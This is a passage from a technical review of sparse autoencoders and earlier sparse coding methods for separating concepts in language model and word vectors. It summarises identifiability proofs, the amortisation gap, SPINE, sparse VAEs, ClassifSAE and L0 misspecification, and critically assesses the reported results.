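The first step of the proof shows that, under the first three assumptions, perfect reconstruction determines the code up to an invertible linear mixture of the true changes, which is the rotation problem again. The second step, from Lachapelle and colleagues, rules out mixing because it makes the code denser. Since the sizes of the changes vary continuously, their contributions to a latent almost never cancel, so a latent is almost always non-zero when any concept it depends on has changed. Since the mixture is invertible, one can assign each concept a different latent that depends on it. That latent is active at least as often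 as its concept changes. If it depends on a second concept as well, it is also active in pairs where only the second one changes. The fourth assumption ensures that such pairs exist, so the average L0 exceeds the limit.

Suppose each pair changes exactly two of tense, voice and sentiment, with the three combinations equally common. The clean code activates two latents for every pair. If the tense latent instead holds tense plus voice, a pair that changes voice and sentiment activates all three latents, and the average number of active latents rises to 2.33. The limit therefore excludes this mixture, even though no pair changes just one concept.

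This argument depends on L0, the number of nonzero latents. In practice, Joshi and colleagues limited L1 instead, and the guarantee doesn't apply to it. For example, if the strengths of the two concepts that usually occur together vary slightly around 1, the difference between them is almost never exactly zero, so L0 is lower on the true axes. L1 hardly changes and is still lower on the mixed axes.

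The researchers ran their experiments on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. They scored each method by matching latents to labelled concepts and averaging the correlations, so a score of 1 is a perfect match. They compared against public SAEs trained on large data sets, SAEs they trained from scratch, and linear probes.

| Data | Model | Sparse Shift Autoencoder | Public SAE | Best SAE trained from scratch | Probe |
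|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and language, either or both changing | Gemma | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| | Pythia | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Two correlated language changes | Gemma | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| | Pythia | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Sycophancy | Gemma | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| | Pythia | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.98 |

The first two data sets consist of word pairs, such as occupations in English and French or English and German. The correlated set gives the best evidence for the method, at least on Gemma, where every ordinary SAE scored below 0.6. On Pythia, most of the method's advantage over the public SAE disappears. The new method scored lowest of all on the sycophancy data with Pythia, and the probes did better than it on all four data sets of real text with both models. Joshi and colleagues also report three sets that can't test separation because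 only one concept varies in each.

The word-pair sets are small, at roughly 100 to 200 pairs each. The experiments also depart from the theorem in the number of latents. Nobody knows how many concepts vary in real text, so the researchers used as many latents as the model's vector has dimensions. In a separate test, raising the number of latents above the true number of concepts substantially reduced the match with the labels but made steering more accurate. The researchers set the L1 limit without labels, by choosing values at which runs with different random seeds learned similar latents. This is a sensible response to the problem that Locatello and colleagues found with choosing models, but different runs can learn similar latents that still mix concepts.

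### What a one-step encoder loses

Ordinary SAEs work on single texts, so the guarantee for pairs doesn't cover them. The older theory of sparse coding is more relevant. If few enough concepts are active and their directions are close enough to perpendicular, only one sparse code fits a given vector, and a search can find it. An SAE replaces the search with one weighted sum and one cut-off per latent. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that no encoder of this form can find the right code for every vector once there are more concepts than dimensions and two or more can be active together. They call the shortfall the *amortisation gap*, because the encoder learns one rule for all inputs instead of solving each one separately.

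An example with three concepts shows why. Their directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and only the first two are active, at strengths 1 and 0.4. The readings of the vector along the three directions are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7. After ReLU the code is (0.8, 0, 0), which understates the first concept and misses the second. A search would recover both strengths, because no other code with at most two positive latents gives this vector.

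Changing the encoder's weights wouldn't fix this. If the readings are r₁, r₂ and r₃, the first concept's true strength is ⅔(r₁ − r₃) when the second concept is also present and ⅔(r₁ − r₂) when the third is. A one-step encoder uses a single formula for each latent, so it gets at least one of these cases wrong.

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on artificial data with 16 concepts in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. They first trained the encoders on the true codes, which left the encoder's form as the only difficulty. An encoder with a wide hidden layer reached a correlation about 0.1 higher than the SAE's. When the methods had to learn both codes and directions, sparse coding, which searches for each code, beat the SAE by about 10% on both. A weak encoder can therefore also make the learned directions less accurate. The gap was larger with 1,000 concepts in 200 dimensions.

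The results on GPT-2 are less clear. The researchers scored 500 latents from each method by how well a language model's descriptions predicted their activity. The median score was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer and about 0.6 for both the SAE and sparse coding. If a more exact search fully explained this gain, sparse coding should have improved too. The researchers suspect that they trained sparse coding badly, and they do not explain why the encoder with a hidden layer did better. They did not test TopK or JumpReLU.

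Even so, the result weakens the worry that a stronger encoder would find concepts the language model can't extract. O'Neill and colleagues reply that a layer's vectors already result from many rounds of computation, so limiting the encoder to a single weighted sum is oddly strict. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), which studies image models, likewise treats the SAE as an approximation to sparse coding, with a gap that closes only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough.

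Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, ask when an SAE recovers the true strengths exactly. They assume that concepts occur independently and that the encoder and decoder share the same weights. They leave out the L1 penalty, so it does not cause the shrinkage they find. In one example, three concepts have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two point in opposite directions. The SAE's code is (0.5, 0.2, 0), which makes the weakest concept look like the strongest. The two opposite concepts cancel to 0.2 in the input vector, so no encoder could distinguish them from a single weak concept.

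The paper derives a formula for the best encoder, in which each latent reads along its concept's direction. The formula can't be exactly right for three directions in a plane, because the reconstruction is too short whenever two readings are positive. Making all the weights slightly larger would reduce the error, but no choice of weights closes the encoder gap.

Cui and colleagues also prove that recovery becomes exact as the probability of each concept being active approaches zero, if no two directions form an acute angle. Almost no text then has two active concepts, so concepts don't interfere with each other. In their simulations with 200 concepts in 20 dimensions, latents responded to fewer concepts as the concepts became rarer.

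One partial remedy is to give less weight to reconstruction errors in the dimensions that seem most mixed, using low variance as the sign of mixing. On Pythia-160M, this raised the average description-based score by 3.8 percentage points. That is weak evidence of recovery, because barely trained dictionaries can also score well.

### What a latent should measure

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic problem in *Concept Component Analysis*. Even a perfectly sparse code is hard to judge without a definition of what value a latent should take when its concept is present. To provide one, they propose a model in which hidden concepts, each with a few possible values, generate both a text and its next word. They prove that, under this model, a language model trained to predict the next word represents text with vectors that are approximately weighted sums of *log-probabilities*, the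 logarithms of the probability of each concept value given the text.

The proof requires three conditions. The possible next words must have output weights varied enough to span the vector space. The text must leave almost no doubt about the concepts behind it. Seeing the next word must barely change which concepts are likely. The second condition is a strong assumption for short or ambiguous texts.

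If the result holds, an SAE's penalty acts on the wrong quantity. A concept that is 99% likely has a log-probability of −0.01, while one that is 1% likely has −4.6, so pushing latents towards zero moves them towards certainty that the concept is present. Liu and colleagues drop the ReLU from the encoder and apply the L1 penalty after a function that is roughly exponential for negative values, which turns very negative latents into numbers near zero. They also normalize the latents to limit overfitting.

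They compared the resulting latents with supervised estimates of the log-probabilities for 27 concepts, in language models from three families. Correlations were about 0.70 to 0.80 for the new latents and 0.60 to 0.70 for SAEs. This comparison favours the new method because it, unlike SAEs, is designed to produce log-probabilities. In a fairer test, they trained classifiers on 113 data sets with only a few examples each. The new latents often did better, but the differences were not statistically significant.

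Part of the disagreement may also be about which value counts as zero. If absent concepts all have roughly the same low log-probability, the constant offset in an ordinary SAE can absorb it, so that absent concepts are zero and present ones are positive. The two methods would then differ mainly for concepts whose probability varies a lot between texts, including those where the model is unsure.

### How well the assumptions fit text

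The best argument for sparsity in text is that most concepts are rare. But many rare concepts can be active at once. A latent may fire on only one token in thousands, yet if each token has 64 active latents, they can all interfere with one another. Exact recovery, as Cui and colleagues define it, would require far fewer active latents per token. Sparse coding theory allows many active concepts if their directions are nearly perpendicular and the encoder can search for the right combination.

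Joshi and colleagues doubt that language models meet the first of these conditions, because concepts such as truthfulness and harmlessness are correlated. But correlated concepts don't necessarily have overlapping directions. Concepts that often occur in the same texts can have perpendicular directions, as in the calculation above, where the penalty still mixed them, and concepts that never occur together can have similar directions. Text probably has both overlapping directions, which make the code harder to find, and frequent co-occurrence, which makes training more likely to settle on the wrong dictionary.

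Some of the assumptions behind the guarantee for pairs also fit text badly. The guarantee assumes that changes vary continuously in size, which excludes any change that takes only a few values. If switching from present to past always changes tense by a fixed amount, and switching from active to passive always changes voice by a fixed amount, the two changes can cancel exactly in a mixed latent. Joshi and colleagues' word pairs mostly involve switches of this kind, such as masculine to feminine. The assumption could still hold if the model encodes the same switch more strongly in some contexts than in others, which seems likely but needs checking. The right L0 limit is also unknown for real text, and toy experiments with ordinary SAEs suggest that a wrong limit makes latents mix concepts.

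Pairs of texts help when one concept implies another. Any text that mentions a poodle also mentions a dog, so single texts never show the poodle concept alone. Replacing *poodle* with *beagle* changes the poodle concept but not the dog concept, and replacing *beagle* with *cat* changes only the dog concept of the two. The requirement that concepts change separately can therefore hold even when one never appears without the other.

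How useful this is depends on the choice of pairs, which need to share most of their content. Joshi and colleagues suggest that any two texts from a data set will do, but if each text expresses k rare concepts, two unrelated texts differ in up to 2k of them, so their difference is less sparse than either text alone. Across a large collection of such pairs, nearly every concept would also vary in some pair. The guarantee requires that no more concepts vary than the vector has dimensions, and superposition violates this requirement. A language model can easily write closely matched pairs, but someone then has to decide which concepts the pairs should vary.

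## Sparse word vectors, sentence autoencoders and text classifiers

Researchers used sparsity penalties to try to separate concepts in text for about a decade before they fitted sparse autoencoders to large language models. They started with word vectors, where each word has the same vector in every context and a latent can be checked by listing the words that activate it most. Later they built sparsity into sentence autoencoders and text classifiers. The models used in the word and sentence experiments have since been replaced by ones that compute a new vector for each word in context. But several of the loss terms and tests from those experiments are still in use, and some of the experiments used generated sentences, so the researchers knew the right concepts in advance.

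### Word vectors with readable coordinates

The individual coordinates of dense word vectors can be hard to interpret. In one set of GloVe vectors, one of the largest coordinates for *mathematics* is also large for *intelligence*, *government*, *foreign* and *security*, and another is also large for *robes*, *aviation* and *dioceses*. In 2012 Brian Murphy, Partha Talukdar and Tom Mitchell proposed *non-negative sparse embeddings* as a more readable alternative to dense vectors. They started from counts of how often words occur together and wrote each word as a sum of a few latents, none of which could be negative.

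*SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) justifies both restrictions, sparsity and non-negativity, by the way people describe things. Someone describing Pittsburgh might mention its erratic weather and large bridges, but wouldn't list the absence of the Statue of Liberty. Ruling out negative values also stops a latent from representing one concept with positive values and an unrelated one with negative values.

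Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, converted existing word vectors instead of starting from counts. They looked for a dictionary D, and a code a for each word vector x, that minimize the total over all words of

‖x − Da‖² + λ‖a‖₁ + τ‖D‖²

The method optimizes each word's code directly, so it has no encoder. The last term limits the size of the directions, since larger directions would allow smaller codes and so a lower L1 penalty. With 3,000 latents for 300-coordinate GloVe vectors, 91% of the code values were zero. About 270 latents were therefore active per word, nearly as many as the original vector has coordinates. Recent sparse autoencoders often activate a few dozen at a time.

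The sparse codes scored on average 4.2 points higher than the original vectors across four kinds of word vector and seven tasks, such as sentiment and topic classification. This gain may come more from the length of the codes than from their sparsity. Performance on the GloVe vectors rose with the number of latents until the codes were ten times as long as the originals. Two simpler methods, which kept the original length and rounded each value to 0, 1 or −1, did slightly worse than the original vectors. Faruqui and colleagues also replaced every non-zero latent with 1, and these binary codes scored on average 0.6 points higher than the graded ones, so which latents are active seems to matter more for tasks like these than how active they are.

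*Word Equations* (2020) uses named directions, which belong to other words or to grammatical features, instead of anonymous latents. Its equation for *carbon* has 20 terms and starts with 0.79 × *nitrogen* − 0.38 × capitalization + 0.3 × *fossil*. Another term gives the noun feature a weight of −0.21, although *carbon* is a noun. This negative weight probably corrects for the *nitrogen* term, which contributes too much of what nouns have in common. Even a clearly named latent can therefore be misleading when read on its own.

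### SPINE and the word intrusion test

SPINE is an autoencoder with 1,000 latents, trained on the vectors of 15,000 common words. A capped version of ReLU keeps every latent between 0 and 1. Besides the reconstruction error, the loss has two terms for sparsity:

- The *average sparsity loss* takes each latent's mean activity r over all words and adds max(0, r − ρ)², where the target ρ is 0.15. Unlike the classic activation-rate penalty, it costs nothing for a latent to be less active than the target.
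- The *partial sparsity loss* adds z(1 − z) for every latent z, averaged over the words. It is zero when z is exactly 0 or 1 and largest when z is 0.5.

The second term is necessary because a low average doesn't guarantee a sparse code. A latent with the value 0.5 on each of four words has the same mean as one with the values 1, 1, 0 and 0, but its partial sparsity loss is 0.25 instead of 0. At similar reconstruction error, adding the term made the codes 22% sparser for GloVe and 67% sparser for word2vec, another widely used set of word vectors.

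Subramanian and colleagues also tried an L1 penalty, but to make the latents equally coherent, they had to set the penalty so high that reconstruction suffered. They point out that L1 ignores how activity is spread across latents. If one latent is active for every word and another for none, the L1 penalty is the same as if each were active for half of the words, although the first arrangement carries no information. The average sparsity loss penalizes the latent that is always active.

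The researchers used *word intrusion*, a test from research on topic models, to find out whether people could make sense of the latents. A judge sees five words in random order. Four are the words that activate a latent most. The fifth, the intruder, comes from the bottom half of that latent's ranking but from the top 10% of another latent's, so it isn't just an unusual word. In an example from Faruqui and colleagues, the words are *naval*, *industrial*, *technological*, *marine* and *identity*, and the intruder is *identity*. A judge guessing at random would pick the intruder 20% of the time.

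Subramanian and colleagues tested 300 random latents from each sparse code and gave each question to three crowd workers. The table shows how often at least two of the three found the intruder.

| Starting vectors | Original coordinates | Method of Faruqui and colleagues | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% |
| word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% |

The original coordinates were hardly better than chance. Faruqui and colleagues had reported higher figures, 57% for the original vectors and 71% for their codes, but they tested only the 25 highest-variance coordinates of each kind of vector. The comparison in the table also favours SPINE somewhat. Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings using an automatic measure of how coherent the latents are, whereas the older method's settings came from a word similarity task. They also cut the older method's code from 3,000 latents to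 1,000 to match SPINE.

Even so, a gap of 33 to 40 points is hard to explain by tuning alone. The test doesn't measure how a latent behaves outside its top four words. With a mean activity of 0.15, a SPINE latent could be fully active for 2,250 of the 15,000 training words, so it could pass the test and still respond to several other concepts among its lower-ranked words.

Some of SPINE's latents separate the senses of a word. In the word2vec version, *remote* activates one latent for villages and hamlets and another for buttons, clicks and passwords.

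SPINE's effect on accuracy depended on the starting vectors. It did better than the original vectors on six of seven tasks with GloVe, but on only three with word2vec. On word similarity, which compares distances between vectors with human ratings, it did worse with both (64.8 against 66.8 for GloVe and 62.8 against 68.4 for word2vec). With 2,000 or more latents, the code became more interpretable but did much worse on the tasks. Subramanian and colleagues describe the extreme case, a code with a separate latent for every word, which would be perfectly readable but would not show that any two words have something in common.

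### Sparse priors for sentence autoencoders

A sentence autoencoder compresses a whole sentence into one code, and its decoder reconstructs the sentence word by word. Most attempts to disentangle such codes used the *variational autoencoder* (VAE). Its encoder outputs a distribution for each latent, described by a mean and a spread, and the decoder uses a value drawn at random from each distribution. The loss adds a penalty for how far these distributions are from a fixed one, called the *prior*, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same.

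The prior is usually a standard bell curve for every latent, which brings back the rotation problem. Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2019) proved in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* that rotating the latents does not change the loss under this prior. This is also true of the *β-VAE*, a popular variant that multiplies the penalty by β. Changing β mainly controls how much the ranges of different inputs overlap, and does not make training favor one latent per concept over latents that mix concepts.

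A *spike-and-slab* prior removes this symmetry by drawing each latent from a very narrow peak at zero (the spike) with probability γ and from an ordinary bell curve (the slab) otherwise. If γ is 0.8 and there are two latents, both are near zero 64% of the time, exactly one is active 32% of the time, and both are active 4% of the time. Plotted against each other, they form the same cross as two rare concepts. Codes with many active latents are improbable under this prior, so training penalizes them, and the encoder learns to activate mainly the latents that improve reconstruction most.

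Mathieu and colleagues used this prior in a model that later papers call *MAT-VAE*. Its loss has an extra term that compares the distribution of codes over the whole data set with the prior. The encoder still gives each latent a normal distribution, so inactive latents come close to zero without reaching it. Researchers therefore assess sparsity in these models with the Hoyer measure instead of counting zeros.

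### Why powerful decoders ignore the code

All of these models have trouble with text because the decoder sees the previous words as well as the code. Suppose a sentence mentions one of ten equally common years. Without the code, the decoder's best prediction of the year has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. With the code, it can predict the year perfectly and reduce that loss to zero, but encoding the year adds at least 2.3 to the KL penalty. Once the decoder has learned the statistics of the sentences, using the code therefore doesn't lower the total loss. Training often ends in *posterior collapse*, in which the encoder outputs the prior for every sentence and the decoder ignores the code.

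The usual remedy is to give the KL penalty a weight below 1. At a weight of 0.2, the penalty for encoding the year is only about 0.46. Another remedy is to set a target for the KL divergence, as the *CCI-VAE* does, so that the code has to carry a certain amount of information.

*Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement of Text* (Zhang, Prokhorov and Shareghi, 2021) compared these models on two sets of generated sentences. Each of the 720,000 YNOC sentences combines a year, a name, an occupation and a city in one of three templates, such as "in [year], [name] was a [occupation] in [city]". The POS sentences follow a simple grammar with up to five words for each part of speech, and the concept to recover is which word fills each part of speech. Some sentences lack certain parts of speech, such as prepositions.

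The researchers trained nine models five times each and rated them with six published disentanglement scores. For each data set, they counted how many of the 18 top-three places, three per score, each model took. One model took seven places, more than the number of scores, so the places presumably went to single runs rather than to averages. The table shows six of the nine models.

| Model | YNOC: Hoyer | YNOC: active latents (of 4) | YNOC: places | POS: Hoyer | POS: active latents (of 8) | POS: places |
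|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.22 | 4.0 | 1 | 0.30 | 8.0 | 3 |
| VAE | 0.03 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.2 | 3 |
| β-VAE, KL weight 0.2 | 0.30 | 1.0 | 3 | 0.25 | 2.8 | 3 |
| CCI-VAE, KL target 10 | 0.30 | 3.4 | 2 | 0.28 | 4.0 | 1 |
| MAT-VAE, KL weight 0.1 | 0.36 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.29 | 3.0 | 3 |
| MAT-VAE, KL weight 0.01 | 0.43 | 3.2 | 7 | 0.28 | 8.0 | 1 |

An active latent is one whose mean varies noticeably from sentence to sentence. On YNOC the sparsest model did best by a wide margin. It also had more active latents than most of the others, which matters because a single latent can hardly represent four concepts separately. But the CCI-VAE and the plain autoencoder had at least as many active latents and took only two places and one place, respectively. This is some evidence that sparsity itself helped. The usual explanation doesn't fit, though, because every YNOC sentence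 has a year, a name, an occupation and a city, so no concept is ever absent.

On POS, where some concepts are absent, the same MAT-VAE took one place. This is weak evidence against sparsity, because the sparse prior failed to produce sparse codes there. The plain autoencoder, which has no sparsity term, had a slightly higher Hoyer score. The ranking is also doubtful, because the ordinary VAE took three places even though it had collapsed on POS, with a KL divergence of 0.01. Zhang and colleagues add that the scores varied so much between runs that no model was clearly the best.

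The researchers also examined the sentences that the decoders produced. They trained models on sequences of four letters, each with 20 variants, and then moved from one code to another by changing one latent at a time. In the model that scored highest on one metric, only the first letter ever changed. In the model that scored highest on another metric, changing the first latent altered the first two letters, and the other two never changed. A high score therefore didn't mean that the decoder used the latents separately.

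Supplying the code to the decoder at every word instead of only at the start raised the number of active latents on POS from 2.2 to 4.0 and often improved the disentanglement scores considerably.

### A switch for each latent

Prokhorov, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Sparse Sentence Encoding without Supervision*, had already found that MAT-VAE doesn't reach a steady level of sparsity on text, whatever its settings. In their *hierarchical sparse VAE*, the encoder sets the probability γ that a latent is off, separately for each sentence and each latent. The prior on γ is a Beta distribution. If its two parameters are 8 and 2, for example, γ averages 0.8 under the prior. The encoder's distribution for each latent is also a spike and a slab, so it can switch a latent off almost completely. With this design, the researchers could control sparsity by changing the two Beta parameters.

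Prokhorov and colleagues tested the codes by training a small classifier on them while keeping the encoder fixed. They used Yelp reviews (five ratings), Yahoo questions (ten topics) and DBpedia encyclopedia entries (14 categories). Among models with similar reconstruction error, the sparse codes were generally about as accurate as the dense ones, though slightly worse on Yelp when the code had 32 latents rather than 768. They report that, across all their experiments, more sparsity tended to go with lower accuracy. Adding an L1 penalty to an ordinary VAE sometimes improved accuracy but didn't make the codes sparser by the Hoyer measure. The penalty may have shrunk all the latents by the same factor, which leaves that measure unchanged.

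Differences in word frequency seem to explain the exception on Yelp. With 32 latents, different topics in DBpedia and Yahoo activated different sets of latents, but different Yelp ratings did not. Word frequencies differ much more between DBpedia categories than between Yelp ratings, so a code trained to reconstruct the words will encode the category before the rating. A sparse autoencoder trained without labels may likewise use its latents for whatever helps reconstruction most and leave out the concept someone cares about.

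Researchers have since largely moved from training sparse sentence models to fitting sparse autoencoders on existing models. This avoids posterior collapse, because the autoencoder reconstructs a vector instead of generating a sentence word by word.

### A classifier that has to show its excerpts

Training on labels is one way to make a code represent what matters for a task. *EDUCE* (Bouchacourt and Denoyer, 2019) classifies text using ten binary latents. For each latent, the model picks an excerpt of three to ten words and decides from this excerpt alone whether the latent is on. A linear classifier then predicts the label from the ten latents. Nobody labels the latents themselves, but a person can read the excerpts that turn each one on.

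Training only to predict the label gave latents with overlapping excerpts. An L1 penalty limits how many latents are on, but it is the same whether their excerpts are similar or different. Bouchacourt and Denoyer therefore added a second classifier that predicts which latent an excerpt came from. Its error is part of the loss, so training favors excerpts that the classifier can match to the right latent. This also encourages sparsity, because the error counts only latents that are on, and the model can reduce it by switching off latents whose excerpts are hard to classify.

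After training, the researchers fitted a new excerpt classifier to every version of the model to measure how distinct the latents were. Each cell of the table lists the accuracy on the actual task first and the new classifier's accuracy second.

| Version | DBpedia | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network that reads the whole text | 98.8%, no latents | 92.1%, no latents |
| Ten latents, no extra term | 97.4%, 26% | 88.2%, 31% |
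| Ten latents, L1 penalty | 96.5%, 44% | 86.3%, 56% |
| Ten latents, excerpt classifier | 97.0%, 82% | 87.5%, 78% |

Most of the loss in accuracy came from reducing the text to ten yes-or-no values, which lowered accuracy by about 4 points on AG News, a set of news articles with four topics. The L1 penalty lowered it by another 2 points and the excerpt classifier by less than 1. The second figure favours EDUCE, because EDUCE was trained with the same kind of classifier. It also shows only that the excerpts are distinguishable, not that each latent matches a concept. One AG News latent responded to both "his ever-growing swimming" and "launch of a video display chip", and the researchers found it unclear.

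Beer reviews allowed an independent check because people had marked which sentences in the test reviews were about appearance, smell, palate or taste. In EDUCE, 97% of the words in one latent's excerpts came from sentences about appearance, and 92% of another's came from sentences about smell. Two more latents mostly covered palate, and a fifth was split between smell (56%) and taste (41%), which reviewers often discuss together. EDUCE's squared error in predicting the ratings was about a third higher than a network's that read the whole review.

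### Sparse autoencoders trained for one task

A more recent approach applies a sparse autoencoder to a language model that already classifies texts. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, started with an ordinary TopK autoencoder and found that some latents were active on a large share of the texts and strongly correlated with each other. They attribute this to the small data sets, which the autoencoder sees many times. Their version, *ClassifSAE*, reads one vector per text, taken from the token whose vector the model uses for its decision. At most ten latents can be active at once. Two further terms in the loss shape the code:

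- A small classifier has to reproduce the language model's decision from a chosen subset of the latents. This pushes information about the task into that subset and leaves the other latents to reconstruct the rest of the vector.
- An activation-rate loss limits how many texts can activate a latent. At a limit of 10%, a latent can be active on 50 texts in a batch of 500 for free. If it is active on more, the loss adds up its weaker values, beyond the 50 strongest.

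The researchers tested seven language models on four tasks: news topics, film reviews, offensive tweets and the sentiment of tweets. They set each method to find 20 latents. The baselines were a plain TopK autoencoder, independent component analysis (which looks for statistically independent directions) and two methods designed to explain classifiers, ConceptSHAP and HI-Concept. The table gives the averages over the four tasks for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

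| Method | Decisions preserved | Label changes when a latent is removed | Similarity of texts | Texts per latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent components | 99.5% | 3.1% | 0.01 | 100% |
| ConceptSHAP | 96.1% | 2.9% | 0.26 | 32% |
| HI-Concept | 99.4% | 26.2% | 0.06 | 59% |
| TopK autoencoder | 94.5% | 9.0% | 0.15 | 35% |
| ClassifSAE | 97.1% | 12.0% | 0.47 | 10% |

The first column shows how often the language model makes the same decision when the reconstruction replaces its own vector. With ClassifSAE, the decision changed on about 2% to 4% of texts, depending on the model. The second column covers only texts on which the removed latent was active. The third measures how similar in meaning the texts that activate a latent are, according to a separate sentence encoder. Zero is roughly the average for any two texts in the data set.

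A latent that is active on every text can't score above that average, so limiting the activation rate removes an obstacle to high similarity. But a random tenth of the texts would also score about zero, so ClassifSAE's latents must have picked out texts with something in common. Those texts might share little more than a label, since articles on the same topic are similar anyway. Some latents were clearly narrower than a label, though. For news articles, the researchers found one for technology corporations and another for cybersecurity and spam.

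HI-Concept's latents changed the decision more often, which is what its training loss rewards. But a high rate of label changes doesn't show that a latent is disentangled, because a latent that simply stored the label would change many decisions while explaining nothing. ClassifSAE usually had the best similarity and the second-highest rate of label changes. The exceptions were small. On Llama 3.1, ConceptSHAP's texts were slightly more similar (0.39 against 0.37), and on Mistral the plain autoencoder's latents changed the label slightly more often than ClassifSAE's. When the researchers removed the new terms one at a time, they found that the classifier was responsible for much of the effect on decisions and that the activation-rate loss improved similarity. ClassifSAE also trained much faster than HI-Concept (14 minutes against 84 for Llama on the news articles) because it doesn't run any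 part of the language model during training.

A simpler option is to leave the autoencoder unchanged and search its latents. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for a BERT model that classifies news articles, using an autoencoder with 8 of its 6,144 latents active per token. Their tool, SAEfarer, ranks latents by how they relate to the model's decisions. For example, it can list the latents most often active when the model misclassifies a technology article as business. Five doctoral students who tried it liked the rankings, but some found latents they couldn't interpret, or whose behaviour they couldn't reproduce with their own test sentences. One said the tool "will be limited by the quality of the SAEs".

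### Sparse weights between concepts and labels

Text concept bottleneck models usually apply sparsity at a different point, and they don't need it to discover concepts because their latents are named from the start. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Chung-En Sun and colleagues (2024) asked a language model to list concepts that matter for a task, then used a sentence encoder to score how well each text matches each concept. They trained one layer to predict these scores and a final linear layer to predict the label from the predicted scores. The penalty on the final layer's weights includes an L1 term.

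This penalty makes explanations shorter. A list of ten reasons for a five-star rating might be useful, but a list of 200 concepts with small weights hardly is. The researchers reported accuracy close to that of ordinary classifiers. But in this design the concept scores are fixed before the final layer trains, so the penalty can't make them purer. If information about the food has leaked into the latent for "friendly service", a sparse final layer will still use that information, and the explanation will list only the service.

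*SparseCBM*, by Zhen Tan and colleagues, prunes a language model's weights separately for each concept, leaving a small subnetwork per concept. People can then see which parts of the model contribute to a concept and adjust them when a prediction is wrong. The sparsity is in the weights, as in the weight-sparse transformers.

### Sentence embeddings for search

Search systems often compare texts by their *sentence embeddings*, single vectors that represent the meaning of a whole sentence. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a TopK autoencoder to the embeddings of 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences from E5, a widely used encoder. The autoencoder has 12,288 latents, 32 of them active per sentence, while each embedding has 1,024 coordinates. Its reconstructions captured 93% of the variance in the embeddings. An autoencoder with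 a third as many latents captured 91%, so tripling the number of latents added little accuracy.

GPT-4o-mini labelled each latent from the ten sentences that activated it most. Some labels are quite specific, such as the critical reception of films and albums, the number 21, or the rhyme scheme of a poem. Other latents seem to respond to spelling more than meaning. One responds to the software Rosetta and to Rosemont Elementary School, and another to the football club, the warship and the Greek hero named Ajax. SPINE had separated the two senses of *remote*, but a sentence autoencoder evidently doesn't always separate the meanings of a word, even with 12 times as many latents and a full sentence of context.

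The low average cosine between directions, 0.04, is weak support for Shin and Kim's inference that the latents represent distinct concepts. Random directions in 1,024 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.025, and two perpendicular latents can each still mix several concepts.

They also tried to steer a search. For the query "The updated safety guidelines applied only to heavy machinery operators", they set a latent labelled "industrial safety" to zero and searched again with the reconstructed vector. The former top result, about safety during maintenance work, dropped to ninth place, and sentences about changes to regulations moved up. One of these, about rest breaks for drivers, is at least related to operating heavy machinery, but another was about permits for film crews. The latent clearly influenced the ranking, but such examples can't show how often this kind of change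 improves a search. They also don't support the paper's claim that setting a latent to zero removes its concept without affecting anything else. Testing that would require measuring how much information about safety remains in the steered vector, and whether information about machinery and operators was lost too.

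## How sparse codes split, absorb and mix concepts

Autoencoders can mix concepts even when training works as intended, because a dictionary of mixed directions can have a lower loss than the correct one. This happens when too few latents are allowed to be active at once, or when the dictionary has too few latents overall. The latent that fires on the football club, the warship and the Greek hero named Ajax might be a result of these limits or of poor training. Large dictionaries have a different problem, in which specific latents fire in place of general ones on some inputs.

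### Limits that allow too few active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that L0 has a correct value, the average number of concepts active in the data, and that other values corrupt the dictionary. Researchers usually treat L0 as a trade-off instead, because fewer active latents make a code easier to read but its reconstruction worse.

They tested this on artificial vectors built from known concepts. In the smallest test, five concepts had perpendicular directions and each was active 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2. The first concept had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five directions. The researchers then started an autoencoder at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, which is possible because BatchTopK only limits the average.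 Training moved it away from that solution. The latents for the other four concepts each gained a component along the first concept's direction, but none along one another's. When the correlations were negative, this component was negative, and when there was no correlation, it did not appear.

Negative mixing could be common in language models, since most subjects rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a French poetry latent that contains a negative component of the Harry Potter direction. Steering with this latent would also push the model's vector away from Harry Potter, and the reverse of a concept's direction may not represent anything in the model.

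The larger test had 50 concepts in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 11, the autoencoder learned the correct dictionary. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed concepts, and the latents for frequent concepts were the worst. The researchers then gave the correct dictionary the same limit of 5 active latents. Its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the mixed dictionary. Researchers often compare autoencoders by their reconstruction error at equal sparsity, and here they would reject the correct one.

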